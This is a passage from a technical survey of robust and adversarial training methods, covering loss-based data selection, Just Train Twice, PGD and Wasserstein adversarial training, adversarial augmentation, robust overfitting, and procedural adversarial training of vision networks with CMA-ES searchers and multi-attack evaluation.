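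On Clothing-1M, the method needed 18 times fewer training steps than uniform sampling, averaged over several architectures. But it scores ten examples for each one it trains on. Scoring an example takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so without spare machines to do the scoring, each step takes about 4.3 times as much computation. Mindermann and colleagues estimate that the method still reduces total computation on Clothing-1M by a factor of 2.7, including the reference model. On clean CIFAR-10, the method reached 80% accuracy in 39 epochs instead of 79, which would not make up for the extra computation. *No Train No Gain* (2023), a study of methods for training language models efficiently, therefore counts scoring as part of the training budget in its main comparison.

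Selection by raw loss and selection by excess loss are both still standard baselines, for example in *Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection* (2025). The reference model in that paper has the same architecture as the learner and trains for 100 epochs, which takes a lot of compute. *BLADE* (2026), which selects data for language models, notes that a fixed reference also becomes less useful as the learner improves, because the gap between the two becomes a poorer measure of what the learner still has to learn. *BLADE* therefore updates the reference during training.

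### Upweighting the errors of a first model

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replace the adversary with a single early look at the learner's errors. They train a model on average loss for a limited number of epochs and list the training examples it gets wrong. Then they train a second model on a dataset that repeats each of those examples many times. The method relies on the first model learning the shortcut before it memorises the exceptions. The worst-group accuracies were:

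| Dataset | Average loss | CVaR | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between average-loss training and group DRO, but it lowered average accuracy by 1.5 to 7.6 points. The baseline was probably undertuned, because the better-tuned average-loss models of Idrissi and colleagues came within 1.5 points of Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and CelebA. The improvement on the two text datasets is more credible, since those models were still 5 and 8 points behind there.

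On Waterbirds, the list of errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19% of the list, compared with 1.2% of the training set. Swapping each listed image for a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the choice of images within a group hardly mattered, and the first model in effect estimates which groups need more weight.

Keeping the list fixed seems important. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt it from the current model's errors, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% with a rebuild every 10 epochs, 72.1% with one every 20, and 88.6% with one every 50. CVaR changes its selection at every step. During training on Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land that it upweighted sometimes fell to 20%, as it selected other images instead.

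The method needs no group labels for training but needs them for validation, to decide when to stop training the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassified. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. CVaR also fell, to 62.0% and 36.1%. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation images were enough to reach 86.9%, but half as many gave only 76.0%.

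Wrong labels remain a danger because the first model's predictions disagree with most of them, so those examples also count as errors. Flipping 2% of the labels in Waterbirds would create about 96 mislabeled examples, more than the 56 waterbirds on land, and the second model would train on many of them repeatedly. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) builds a reference distribution from a small validation set with group labels, giving rare groups a larger share. It then weights each training example by how well it matches that reference within its class, rather than by its loss.

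## Perturbing training images to raise the loss

If an adversary alters images instead of reweighting them, training requires a correct label for each new image. The usual solution is to keep each change so small that the original label must still be correct.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the objective as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

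where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. Most often it contains every $\delta$ that changes no pixel value by more than a radius $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the customary radius is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The maximum now sits inside the average, so the adversary attacks every image separately and can't neglect the easy ones.

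### Gradient ascent within a small radius

A small photograph has thousands of pixel values, far too many for the adversary to try every combination of changes. It holds the learner's parameters fixed and follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the image:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+a\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x_t, y))\big)$$

The adversary raises or lowers each pixel value according to the sign of the gradient, $a$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the radius back within it. Researchers call this method projected gradient descent (PGD), although here the steps increase the loss. After a few steps, the learner trains on the altered image with the original label.

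For example, suppose a linear classifier has two features, a score of $s=2x_1-x_2$, and a loss of $\log(1+e^{-s})$ for an example whose correct label is positive. At $x=(1,1)$, the score is 1 and the loss is 0.31. The gradient of the loss is $(-0.54, 0.27)$, so its sign is $(-1,+1)$. With a step size of 0.2, the first step leads to $(0.8, 1.2)$, where the score is 0.4 and the loss is 0.51. A second step would lead to $(0.6, 1.4)$, but with a radius of 0.25 the projection moves the point back to $(0.75, 1.25)$. The score there is 0.25 and the loss is 0.58, nearly twice the original loss. With a radius above one third, the adversary could have made the classifier predict the wrong label.

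On a linear classifier, a single step of the full radius would have reached the same point, because the gradient always points the same way. In a deep network the gradient's direction changes, and the ascent could get stuck well below the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. For each image, the final losses were nearly the same, though the maxima were far apart. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, but isolated higher maxima that gradients rarely find could still exist. Against their strongest attacks, their best networks were 89% accurate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10. Both results required much larger networks than ordinary classification does.

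### A price on distance

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the fixed radius with a price. The adversary may move an example $x_0$ as far as it likes, but it pays $\gamma$ for each unit of cost $c$, typically a squared distance. Changing the label costs infinitely much. The learner then minimizes the average of

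$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; x_0, y)=\max_{x}\ \big\{\ell(\theta; x, y)-\gamma\,c(x,x_0)\big\}$$

This is a form of Wasserstein DRO. If $P$ is the data distribution and $W(Q,P)$ the lowest average cost of turning $P$ into $Q$, then

$$\max_{Q:\,W(Q,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ =\ \min_{\gamma\ge 0}\ \big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma]\big\}$$

Each penalty thus corresponds to a size $\rho$ of the uncertainty set. For any penalty, the expression in braces on the right-hand side is also a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss.

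The budget $\rho$ limits the average movement, so the adversary can move some examples further than others. In the two-feature case, let the cost be half the squared distance and $\gamma=5$. The adversary moves $(1,1)$ to about $(0.86, 1.07)$. It moves $(2,0)$, which has a score of 4, only one nineteenth as far, because moving that point raises the loss very little. It moves points on the wrong side of the boundary furthest, including any with wrong labels.

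A large penalty coefficient $\gamma$ also makes the adversary's problem easy. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $\gamma$ exceeds $L$, the penalised loss has a single peak and gradient ascent will find it. In the example, $L$ is 1.25, so $\gamma = 5$ is more than enough. Networks with ReLU units don't meet the condition because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero, and finding their worst perturbation is NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth units. However, a large $\gamma$ means a small $\rho$, and they promise only small to moderate robustness. Training also takes 5 to 10 times as long as average-loss training.

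### Adversarial copies of handwritten digits

Training on tiny perturbations helps defend against attackers, but a change of camera or season alters an image far more. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) adapted the penalised form to these larger shifts by measuring distance in the network's last hidden layer instead of in pixels. The adversary could then change colours and textures a great deal, as long as the digit's representation in that layer stayed similar. This worked better on unseen domains than measuring distance in pixels.

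They trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST digits. After every 100 learner steps, the adversary took 15 ascent steps on each of 10,000 images and added the results to the training set under their original labels. Four such rounds made the set five times as large. The network then trained on all of it and faced four other digit collections, from which it had seen nothing. With $\gamma=1$, the accuracies were:

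| Test set | Average loss | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 28.3% | 28.4% | 33.5% |
| MNIST-M (digits on coloured backgrounds) | 54.8% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| SYN (computer-generated digits) | 40.6% | 41.8% | 44.1% |
| USPS (handwritten postal codes) | 78.9% | 77.8% | 76.8% |

Training against the adversary improved accuracy on the three datasets least like MNIST, but accuracy there remained poor. On USPS, which closely resembles MNIST, none of the 44 combinations of penalty and number of rounds matched the baseline's accuracy. Volpi and colleagues attribute this to the worst-case objective, which leads the adversary away from the source distribution and past similar ones. The size of the penalty mattered little. As it varied from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$, accuracy on SVHN after four rounds stayed between 30.4% and 34.6%, with no clear trend, so these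 results give little guidance on how large the uncertainty set should be.

The distance penalty can't be tuned on an unseen domain, so Volpi and colleagues also trained seven networks, each with a different penalty, and used the most confident network for each test image. This raised accuracy further on the datasets least like the training data, but again not on USPS. A method that trains on unlabelled target images was clearly better on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M, but worse on SYN.

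In a second experiment, the network had to label every pixel of a rendered street scene. It trained on one place in one season or weather condition and was tested on others, with the overlap between predicted and true regions scored from 0 to 100. When the network trained on a highway, the adversary improved the score in all 50 combinations of training and test conditions. The largest gains came from training on night scenes, where the average score in a New York-like city rose from 11.7 to 20.5. But when the network trained on that city in spring, the adversary lowered the score in nine of ten tests, and the average on the highway fell from 15.8 to 13.5. Plausibly, training on night images gives a network a narrow bias that almost any variation would reduce, while training on spring daylight doesn't.

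### Augmentation rewarded with the training loss

Ordinary data augmentation also alters images without changing their labels, by rotating, shearing or brightening them. In *Adversarial AutoAugment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) let an adversary choose the alterations. An earlier method, AutoAugment, rewarded its augmentation policy for validation accuracy, which required training thousands of small networks to evaluate candidate policies. Zhang and colleagues instead reward their policy for raising the training loss of the network they are already training.

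In each epoch, a recurrent network generates eight policies, each made of five pairs of operations with a strength for each operation. The learner trains on eight versions of every batch, one per policy. At the end of the epoch, a REINFORCE update makes the policies with above-average loss more likely, using the same estimator as in the simulator case.

This reward doesn't penalise images that no longer show their object, so a policy free to black out the whole picture would produce a high loss every time. Zhang and colleagues prevent this mainly by restricting every operation to a moderate range of strengths. They also add a small entropy term to keep the policy from converging too quickly. Strong alterations became more common during training, but weak ones still made up a considerable share at the end.

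On CIFAR-10, a standard network's error fell to 1.9%, compared with 2.7% for AutoAugment and 3.9% for basic augmentation. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's error fell from 23.7% to 20.6%, but the adversary accounted for only 1.1 of those 3.1 points. Training on eight copies of each image with ordinary augmentation and a different learning-rate schedule lowered the error to 22.7%, and using eight random policies lowered it to 21.7%. Training with the adversary took 1,280 GPU-hours, compared with 160 for ordinary training and 15,160 for AutoAugment, including its search.

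Even that last point may not come from hard examples. In *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations*, Blaas, Suau and colleagues (2021) solved the adversary's problem exactly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by computing the loss on the whole training set under every available policy after each epoch, then using the policy with the highest loss next. Test accuracy was about a point lower than with a baseline that used simple augmentation, while random policies beat the baseline by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The exact adversary chose the two highest strengths 77% of the time. The learned policy chose them less than 30% of the time and spread its choices almost evenly over the operations.

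Blaas and colleagues conclude that the learned adversary probably succeeded because it was bad at maximising the loss, so its noisy choices amounted to slightly harder random augmentation. They used at most two copies of each image and didn't test ImageNet, so their results don't account for the adversary's gain over random policies there. They also tried returning to the easiest alterations at the end of training, so that the learner finished on images close to real ones. This did slightly better than random policies on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100. All these tests used the original distribution, so they don't show which policy would perform better under distribution shift.

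### Adversarial images as extra data

Training only on PGD images usually lowers accuracy on unaltered ones. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) measured 78.2% accuracy on ImageNet for a medium-sized network trained this way, compared with 81.7% for ordinary training. Training on a mix of both kinds of image didn't reliably help either, and it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.2 points.

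They suspected batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features by their mean and variance within the batch. In a mixed batch, these statistics fit neither the clean nor the adversarial images. Their method, AdvProp, gives the adversarial images separate, auxiliary normalisation layers and shares all other parameters between the two kinds of image. The adversary perturbs a clean batch using the auxiliary layers, and the learner minimises the sum of the clean and adversarial losses. The auxiliary layers aren't needed after training. On the ResNet-50, AdvProp turned the 3.2-point drop in accuracy into a 0.4-point gain.

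The gains were larger on shifted images. For the largest network in the main comparison, EfficientNet-B7, Xie and colleagues report:

| Test | Ordinary training | Mixed, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| Corrupted images, error score (lower is better) | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| Difficult natural photographs, accuracy | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |
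| Images with altered texture, accuracy | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |

The adversary produced none of these shifts, since it only changed each pixel by at most four brightness levels. One explanation for the gains is that the perturbations make fine texture unreliable, so the network relies more on shape. Small networks gained less. The smallest improved by only 0.4 points on the difficult photographs, and on ImageNet it did best with the weakest adversary.

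AdvProp takes a lot of compute because each batch needs five passes to build the adversarial images and two more to train. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp did much worse when training was cut to 15 epochs, to match the compute budget of ordinary training, than with full-length training.

### Overfitting to the adversary

Networks can usually train until they fit every example without becoming worse on new data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this fails under adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the error on attacked test images dropped to 43.2% just after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% while the corresponding training error kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

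| Dataset | Radius | Lowest error under attack | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Stopping early is the simplest remedy. With 1,000 training images held out to choose when to stop, a smaller network reached an error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best stopping point in hindsight. The final errors with other remedies were 48.8% for blanking out a patch of each image, 49.1% for blending pairs of images, and 55.2% for a penalty on large parameters. Adding unlabelled images, with labels supplied by an ordinary classifier, was the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping, and only when the two were combined (40.2%). Larger networks were more robust but still overfitted.

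The finding also undercut several years of apparent progress. TRADES, then a leading method, had a published error of 43.4% that relied on stopping training early. Plain PGD training reached 42.3% when it was also stopped early and tested in the same way.

A different failure comes from a weak adversary. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of the full radius, which requires much less computation than PGD but is exact only if the loss is linear in the image. Suppose the radius is 8 brightness levels and, along the gradient, the loss rises from 0.2 to 3 at level 4 and falls to 0.1 at level 8. The single step lands on level 8, so the network trains on a loss of 0.1, whereas PGD with steps of 2 would have stopped at level 4. Training can therefore reduce the training loss by curving the loss around each image, without making the network robust. Rice and colleagues distinguish this failure,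 known as catastrophic overfitting, from robust overfitting. Practitioners can protect against it by taking several smaller steps and monitoring accuracy against a stronger attack than the one used in training.

Testing with a stronger attack matters after multi-step training too. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a modified form of PGD training on SVHN. The modification raised accuracy under PGD from 52.9% to 76.5%, but the gain under a stronger attack, from 35.2% to 42.0%, was less than a third as large.

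Robustness to one kind of perturbation can also fail to carry over to another because the sets of allowed perturbations differ. Rice and colleagues used limits on the change to each pixel value and, separately, on the total Euclidean size of the change. Their usual Euclidean limit of 128/255 lets the adversary change one pixel value by 128 levels, sixteen times the per-pixel limit of 8. But changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives a Euclidean size of about 443/255, well above the Euclidean limit. A guarantee for one set therefore doesn't cover the other, and neither covers a slight rotation, which can change pixels at sharp edges by far more than either limit allows. Training against several kinds of perturbation at once widens the guarantee, but only to the kinds included in training.

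The evidence on natural shifts is mixed. AdvProp improved accuracy on corrupted and unusual photographs, while training against Volpi and colleagues' adversary lowered it on USPS digits. These effects don't follow from robustness to the adversary, so only tests on the shifted data revealed them.

### Hard examples that networks only memorise

Lee and colleagues trace robust overfitting to a minority of training images. They ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images by how often networks misclassified them during training. In PGD training, accuracy on attacked test images began to fall just when the network started to fit the hardest 10,000, after accuracy on the easiest 10,000 had already levelled off.

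The linear example shows why an adversary widens the gap between easy and hard inputs. A perturbation of 0.25 raises the loss by 0.26 at $(1,1)$ but by only 0.02 at $(2,0)$, which is further from the boundary. Lee and colleagues prove a similar result for the size of the gradient in a linear model. In trained networks, they found that a larger perturbation radius made hard images much harder but barely affected easy ones.

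To test for memorisation, they compared networks trained with and without the hardest 5,000 images. With those images in the training set, accuracy on attacked versions of them reached 100%. Without them it was 0%, although easy images that the network had never seen posed no such problem. Part of this contrast is built in, because the ranking picks images that networks get wrong. Training on subsets is stronger evidence:

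| Training images | Ordinary training, clean test images | PGD training, clean | PGD training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 78.5% | 61.6% | 39.6% |
| Hardest 10,000 | 77.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

The hard images were nearly as useful as the easy ones in ordinary training, so most of them can't be mislabelled. Under PGD training, the network learned almost nothing from them, and its accuracy under attack fell below the 10% expected from guessing. Randomly relabelling the 5,000 hardest images in the full training set barely changed final robustness.

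Removing the hardest 10,000 images raised accuracy under a strong attack from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing more than about the hardest fifth reduced the benefit, and with a radius of 2/255 even removing a tenth slightly hurt robustness. The right cut-off depends on the dataset and the radius, so Lee and colleagues prefer to keep every image and soften its label. The harder an image has been, the more of its label's probability they spread over the other classes, which leaves the network less to memorise. This gave 54.0% accuracy under the strong attack and 87.1% on clean images. Softening every label equally, by the average of these amounts, gave only 52.0% under the attack. They didn't test distribution shift, where removing hard images could do more harm if those images come from a group that later becomes common.

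Language models have a related problem with coverage. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained to decline harmful requests while an adversary perturbs the numerical representation of each training prompt. These models become robust near the training prompts but can still fail on an ordinary rewording or a translation. The adversary searches thoroughly around each example, but a few hundred or thousand examples cover very little of natural language.

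To address this, they generate varied new training prompts with a second language model and perturb those as well. They assume that the worst-case loss near any prompt never exceeds $M$ in size, and that the generator's distribution of prompts is, averaged over responses, within $\epsilon$ of the real one in total variation (the largest gap between the probabilities the two assign to any set of prompts). Under these assumptions, they prove that the loss on generated data is within $2M\epsilon$ of the loss on real data. With $M=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the two losses could still differ by 1. The guarantee therefore depends on the generator rather than the adversary, and the generator's distance from real language is hard to measure.

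## Searching a scene generator for the worst case

An adversary that controls a scene generator can search every scene the program can draw, rather than only small changes to existing examples. Khirodkar and Kitani's adversary controlled only a few of its simulator's settings. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng let the adversary control every setting, then judge the learner by the worst scene that a separate, much stronger search can find.

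### A generator without impossible scenes

The generator $g$ is a program that turns $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 into an image and its exact label. The same numbers always produce the same scene. Training aims to lower the learner's highest error on any scene,

$$W(\theta)=\max_{u\in[0,1]^d}\ \ell(\theta; g(u))$$

The uncertainty set here contains every distribution over the parameters, and the worst of them puts all its weight on one scene. A single unsolvable scene would therefore spoil the objective. Instead of subtracting a reference loss, Nugent and Deng try to build generators that can't produce such scenes. Their collection, PAL-Dojo, has four tasks:

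| Task | Parameters | What the learner predicts | Scenes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normals | 25 | The direction that each point of a wavy surface faces | 8,700 |
| Chair-Simple | 13 | Which pixels belong to a chair | 870 |
| Chair-Full | 69 | The same, with up to eight objects in the room | 350 |
| Pose | 49 | The 3D positions of a person's joints | 320 |

The wavy surface carries a checkerboard pattern, whose distortion reveals the slope. In the chair rooms, the program places objects one at a time, moving each to the nearest spot where it doesn't cut into another object or hide too much of one. Without that rule, some images would show only a few legs, which could belong to a chair or a table. The human figures are blends of ten typical poses from motion-capture recordings, after Nugent and Deng removed two upside-down ones. The error includes only visible joints. These rules also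 narrow what the learner practises on, so a low worst-case error in PAL-Dojo doesn't show how well it handles handstands or mostly hidden chairs.

### How CMA-ES searches

The adversary searches with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which needs only a score for each point it tries, so the generator can include discrete choices that have no gradient. De Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues (2026), in *The Modular CMA-ES*, describe it as one of the most widely used methods for problems of this kind. It draws points from a normal distribution, a bell-shaped cloud with centre $m$, overall size $\sigma$ and shape $C$:

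$$u_i = m+\sigma y_i,\qquad y_i\sim\mathcal N(0,C)$$

The search scores the points and ranks them. It then moves the centre of the cloud to a weighted average of roughly the best half, and reshapes the cloud so that steps like the successful ones become more likely.

Suppose the only parameter is the height of a lamp, the cloud has its centre at 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and six draws land at 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80. If the learner's error rises with height, the adversary selects the last three points, and weighting them equally moves the centre to 0.68. The spread of those points around their own mean is only 0.10. Using this as the new spread would halve the cloud's width, and the search could soon stall before reaching the highest error. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains that CMA-ES avoids this by measuring the spread of the selected points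 from the old centre. That gives 0.21 here, so the cloud keeps its width as it moves. A separate rule sets the overall size, $\sigma$, which grows when successive moves of the centre point in similar directions and shrinks when they cancel out.

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so their scale doesn't matter. Scale does matter for the tilted loss, because it weights examples by the exponential of their loss. Nugent and Deng had to set its sharpness to 18.8 for poses and 21,600 for the simpler chair task to get the same effective number of scenes per batch on every task.

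### One batch for searching and training

Nugent and Deng's training algorithm, Simple-PAT (PAT stands for procedural adversarial training), runs 16 CMA-ES searchers alongside the learner. Each training step works as follows:

1. Every searcher proposes 14 scenes, which makes 224, and the program adds 32 scenes drawn uniformly.
2. The generator renders all 256 and the learner makes its predictions.
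3. The errors go to the searchers, which update their clouds after every second step.
4. The learner takes a gradient step on the average loss over the same 256 scenes.
5. After every 40 steps, the algorithm replaces the four least useful searchers with new ones at random positions.

The search adds little computation because every scene the adversary tries is also a training example. The networks are small, with 5 to 7.8 million parameters, and each trains for 20,000 steps, or 5.12 million scenes. They normalise features within each image instead of across the batch, since an adversary that keeps changing the mix of scenes could distort batch statistics.

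Ordinary CMA-ES assumes that the function it searches stays fixed. Here the learner trains on the scenes a searcher finds, so its error on them falls and a different scene becomes the worst. Yang (2017), in *EC for DOPs*, a tutorial on evolutionary search in changing problems, notes that a converged search has difficulty leaving an old optimum. If a searcher has narrowed its sampling around a scene the learner has since mastered, all 14 of its proposals look alike and none has a high error. Updating the searcher after every second step, with 28 scenes instead of 14, makes it less likely to narrow its sampling around a peak that is about to disappear.

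The resets deal with searchers that still get stuck. A searcher's usefulness is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the worst error in its latest proposals, rescaled so that the mean error on the uniform scenes is 0 and the highest error any searcher has found is 1. The second is its distance from the nearest other searcher, divided by the typical distance between two random points. Two searchers on nearly the same worst scene score about $1+0=1$ each, while a distant one with a middling error might score $0.5+0.7=1.2$ and be kept. Because both nearby searchers get the lower score, a reset can remove them together and lose the scene they had found.

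Earlier methods for tracking a moving optimum use similar rules. Yazdani, Yazdani and colleagues (2024), in *A survey of multi-population optimization algorithms for tracking the moving optimum*, describe methods that keep several populations and scatter one when two get too close. Other methods scatter the worst population once the search has converged, so that part of the search is always exploring.

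Simple-PAT's searchers adjust the width of the cloud along each parameter but don't learn how parameters interact, for example that a low lamp is difficult only with a steep surface. With 69 parameters, learning every pairwise relation means estimating 2,415 numbers. By Hansen's rules of thumb, this would take hundreds of updates at 28 scenes per update, but there are only 20 between resets.

### Worst-case and typical error

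Nugent and Deng compared Simple-PAT with uniform sampling under two optimisers, Adam and Muon, and with two ways of reweighting uniform batches, CVaR and the tilted loss. They trained five networks per method on each task, varying the random seed, which gives 25 networks per task. Six search methods then attacked every network with a million queries each. Finally, they tested each network on the worst scenes found against the other 24. The searches against all 25 networks add up to 150 million queries per task. The mean worst-case errors were:

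| Training | Normals | Chair-Simple | Chair-Full | Pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Adam) | 50.6° | 4.66 | 3.22 | 927 mm |
| Uniform (Muon) | 43.4° | 4.78 | 2.50 | 742 mm |
| Tilted loss | 37.4° | 3.21 | 2.23 | 740 mm |
| CVaR | 38.4° | 3.72 | 2.49 | 691 mm |
| Simple-PAT | 27° | 2.16 | 0.87 | 389 mm |

Across the four tasks, Simple-PAT reduced worst-case error by a geometric mean of 2.11 times relative to uniform training with Muon, and 1.75 times relative to the strongest other method on each task. Its remaining failures are serious. The chair columns give log loss per pixel, and on the worst scenes for both chair tasks, Simple-PAT's networks do worse than the 0.69 they would score by assigning a probability of 50% to every pixel. An average joint error of 389 mm is also far too large for any use that depends on knowing where a person's arms are.

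In this setting, training against the adversary made performance on typical scenes only slightly worse, at least as measured by median error. Compared with uniform training with Muon, Simple-PAT raised the median from 16 to 27 mm on poses and from 0.89° to 1.7° on normals. On the chair tasks the median roughly tripled, but it started so low that the increase equals uncertainty about a few pixels. The choice of optimiser matters about as much. Uniform training with Adam had median errors of 26 mm and 1.6°, close to Simple-PAT's, and slightly higher medians than Simple-PAT on both chair tasks.

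A median leaves out rare scenes, so it's useful to look at the highest error in a million uniform draws as well. The next table compares it with the worst case from all six searches against the same network:

| Task | Uniform (Muon), random draws | Uniform (Muon), search | Simple-PAT, random draws | Simple-PAT, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normals | 8.2° | 43.4° | 4.4° | 25.6° |
| Chair-Simple | 0.57 | 4.71 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
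| Chair-Full | 0.03 | 1.91 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Pose | 198 mm | 742 mm | 122 mm | 350 mm |

On Chair-Full, the worst random scene was about twice as bad for Simple-PAT as for uniform training. On Chair-Simple, CVaR did far better than both Simple-PAT and uniform training, with 0.02. So if scenes arrive uniformly in use, the adversary helps on normals and poses but not clearly on chairs. Its main benefit is on scenes so rare that a million random draws miss them, which matters if those scenes are common in use.

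### Scenes that uniform sampling misses

The gap between random draws and search also explains why reweighting helped so little. CVaR and the tilted loss can only change the weight of scenes already in a uniform batch. If the learner fails in a region that fills one ten-millionth of the parameter space, 5.12 million uniform draws have only a 40% chance of hitting it at least once. The learner can't learn much from a single scene, however it is weighted. A searcher can start outside the region and reach it if the error rises gradually along the way.

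Nugent and Deng measured how much this changes the training data on the normals task. They picked six of the 25 parameters and divided the range of each into eight parts, which gives 262,144 bins. Uniform sampling puts about 19 scenes in a typical bin. Under Simple-PAT, the most common count was 5. The most heavily sampled 1% of bins received 40 times as many scenes as under uniform sampling, and the top 0.1% received 176 times as many. If those factors are relative to the average bin, the top 1% contained about 40% of all training scenes. A uniform run would have to be 176 times as long, or about 3.5 million steps, to sample the top 0.1% as often.

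These are the bins that the searchers visited most, but Nugent and Deng did not separately measure whether they were the hardest. Some of the visits may come from searchers staying in bins where the learner had already improved. The 32 uniform scenes in each batch average about 2.4 per bin over a full run, which gives the learner some protection against forgetting ordinary scenes.

### Failures that differ from run to run

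On normals, four of the five Simple-PAT networks had worst-case errors between 19.1° and 28.3°, but the fifth reached 44.3°, no better than uniform training. Because of this one network, the advantage over three of the four baselines wasn't statistically significant. The other thirteen comparisons across the tasks were significant, and in each of them every Simple-PAT network did better than every baseline network.

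Nugent and Deng repeated the normals experiment with fifteen seeds. The mean was again 27°, the median was 24.5°, and the advantage over every baseline was now significant ($p\le 0.002$). Two of the fifteen networks still had worst cases above 40°. On the scenes that caused those failures, the other Simple-PAT networks had a mean error of only 15.7°, so the scenes were learnable. Probably, in some runs, no searcher stayed near them for long enough. Anyone deploying a single network would have to search it for failures first, since a good average over seeds doesn't rule out a bad run.

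### Why the evaluator needs other methods

The worst case a search finds is only a lower bound on the true worst case, so a weak search makes a learner look robust. Random testing is especially weak. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion. Running several nearly identical attacks adds little. Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, because a model can overfit to it.

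Nugent and Deng's evaluation follows this advice. It includes a much stronger form of CMA-ES than training does, with 512 scenes per update instead of 28, a full covariance matrix that captures interactions between parameters, and restarts with growing populations. Hansen notes that large populations help avoid local optima, while small ones usually converge faster. The evaluation also searches against a fixed network, whereas a training search gets 560 scenes between resets, against a network that changes at every step.

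The other searches work differently. Differential evolution and a genetic algorithm recombine members of a population, TuRBO fits a statistical model to earlier results and searches near the best point, DIRECT-L divides the space into boxes and tests their centres, and uniform sampling provides a baseline. On Chair-Simple, the choice of search changed the result dramatically:

| Search | Worst case, uniform (Muon) | Worst case, Simple-PAT |
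|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 4.52 | 0.07 |
| Differential evolution | 2.59 | 0.16 |
| Genetic algorithm | 4.70 | 0.62 |
| TuRBO | 4.44 | 1.71 |

If Nugent and Deng had tested only with CMA-ES, Simple-PAT would have appeared to cut worst-case error 63-fold. Adding the other searches and the scenes found against other networks lowers the measured reduction to 2.2-fold. Even a much stronger version of the search used in training missed most of the remaining failure, probably because training had flattened the slopes that CMA-ES climbs but had not removed every peak.

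To see how robustness changes as attacks get stronger, Nugent and Deng ranked attacks by the error they found against uniform training with Muon, then plotted the error each one found against the other methods. On average, Simple-PAT's worst case rose by 0.08 to 0.45 for each unit of attack strength, depending on the task, compared with 0.70 to 1.02 for the reweighting methods. The exception was Chair-Simple, where Simple-PAT's worst case climbed rapidly once attacks found an error above 4 against uniform training. Nugent and Deng say that TuRBO and the genetic algorithm broke its defence there, although its final error was still lower than that of any other method.

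No search was best for every network and task. CMA-ES found 45 of the 100 worst cases (one for each network on each task), differential evolution 23, TuRBO 17 and the genetic algorithm 15. Work on pixel perturbations has similarly settled on using several attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, uses AutoAttack, a popular package of four different attacks with fixed settings and automatic convergence checks.

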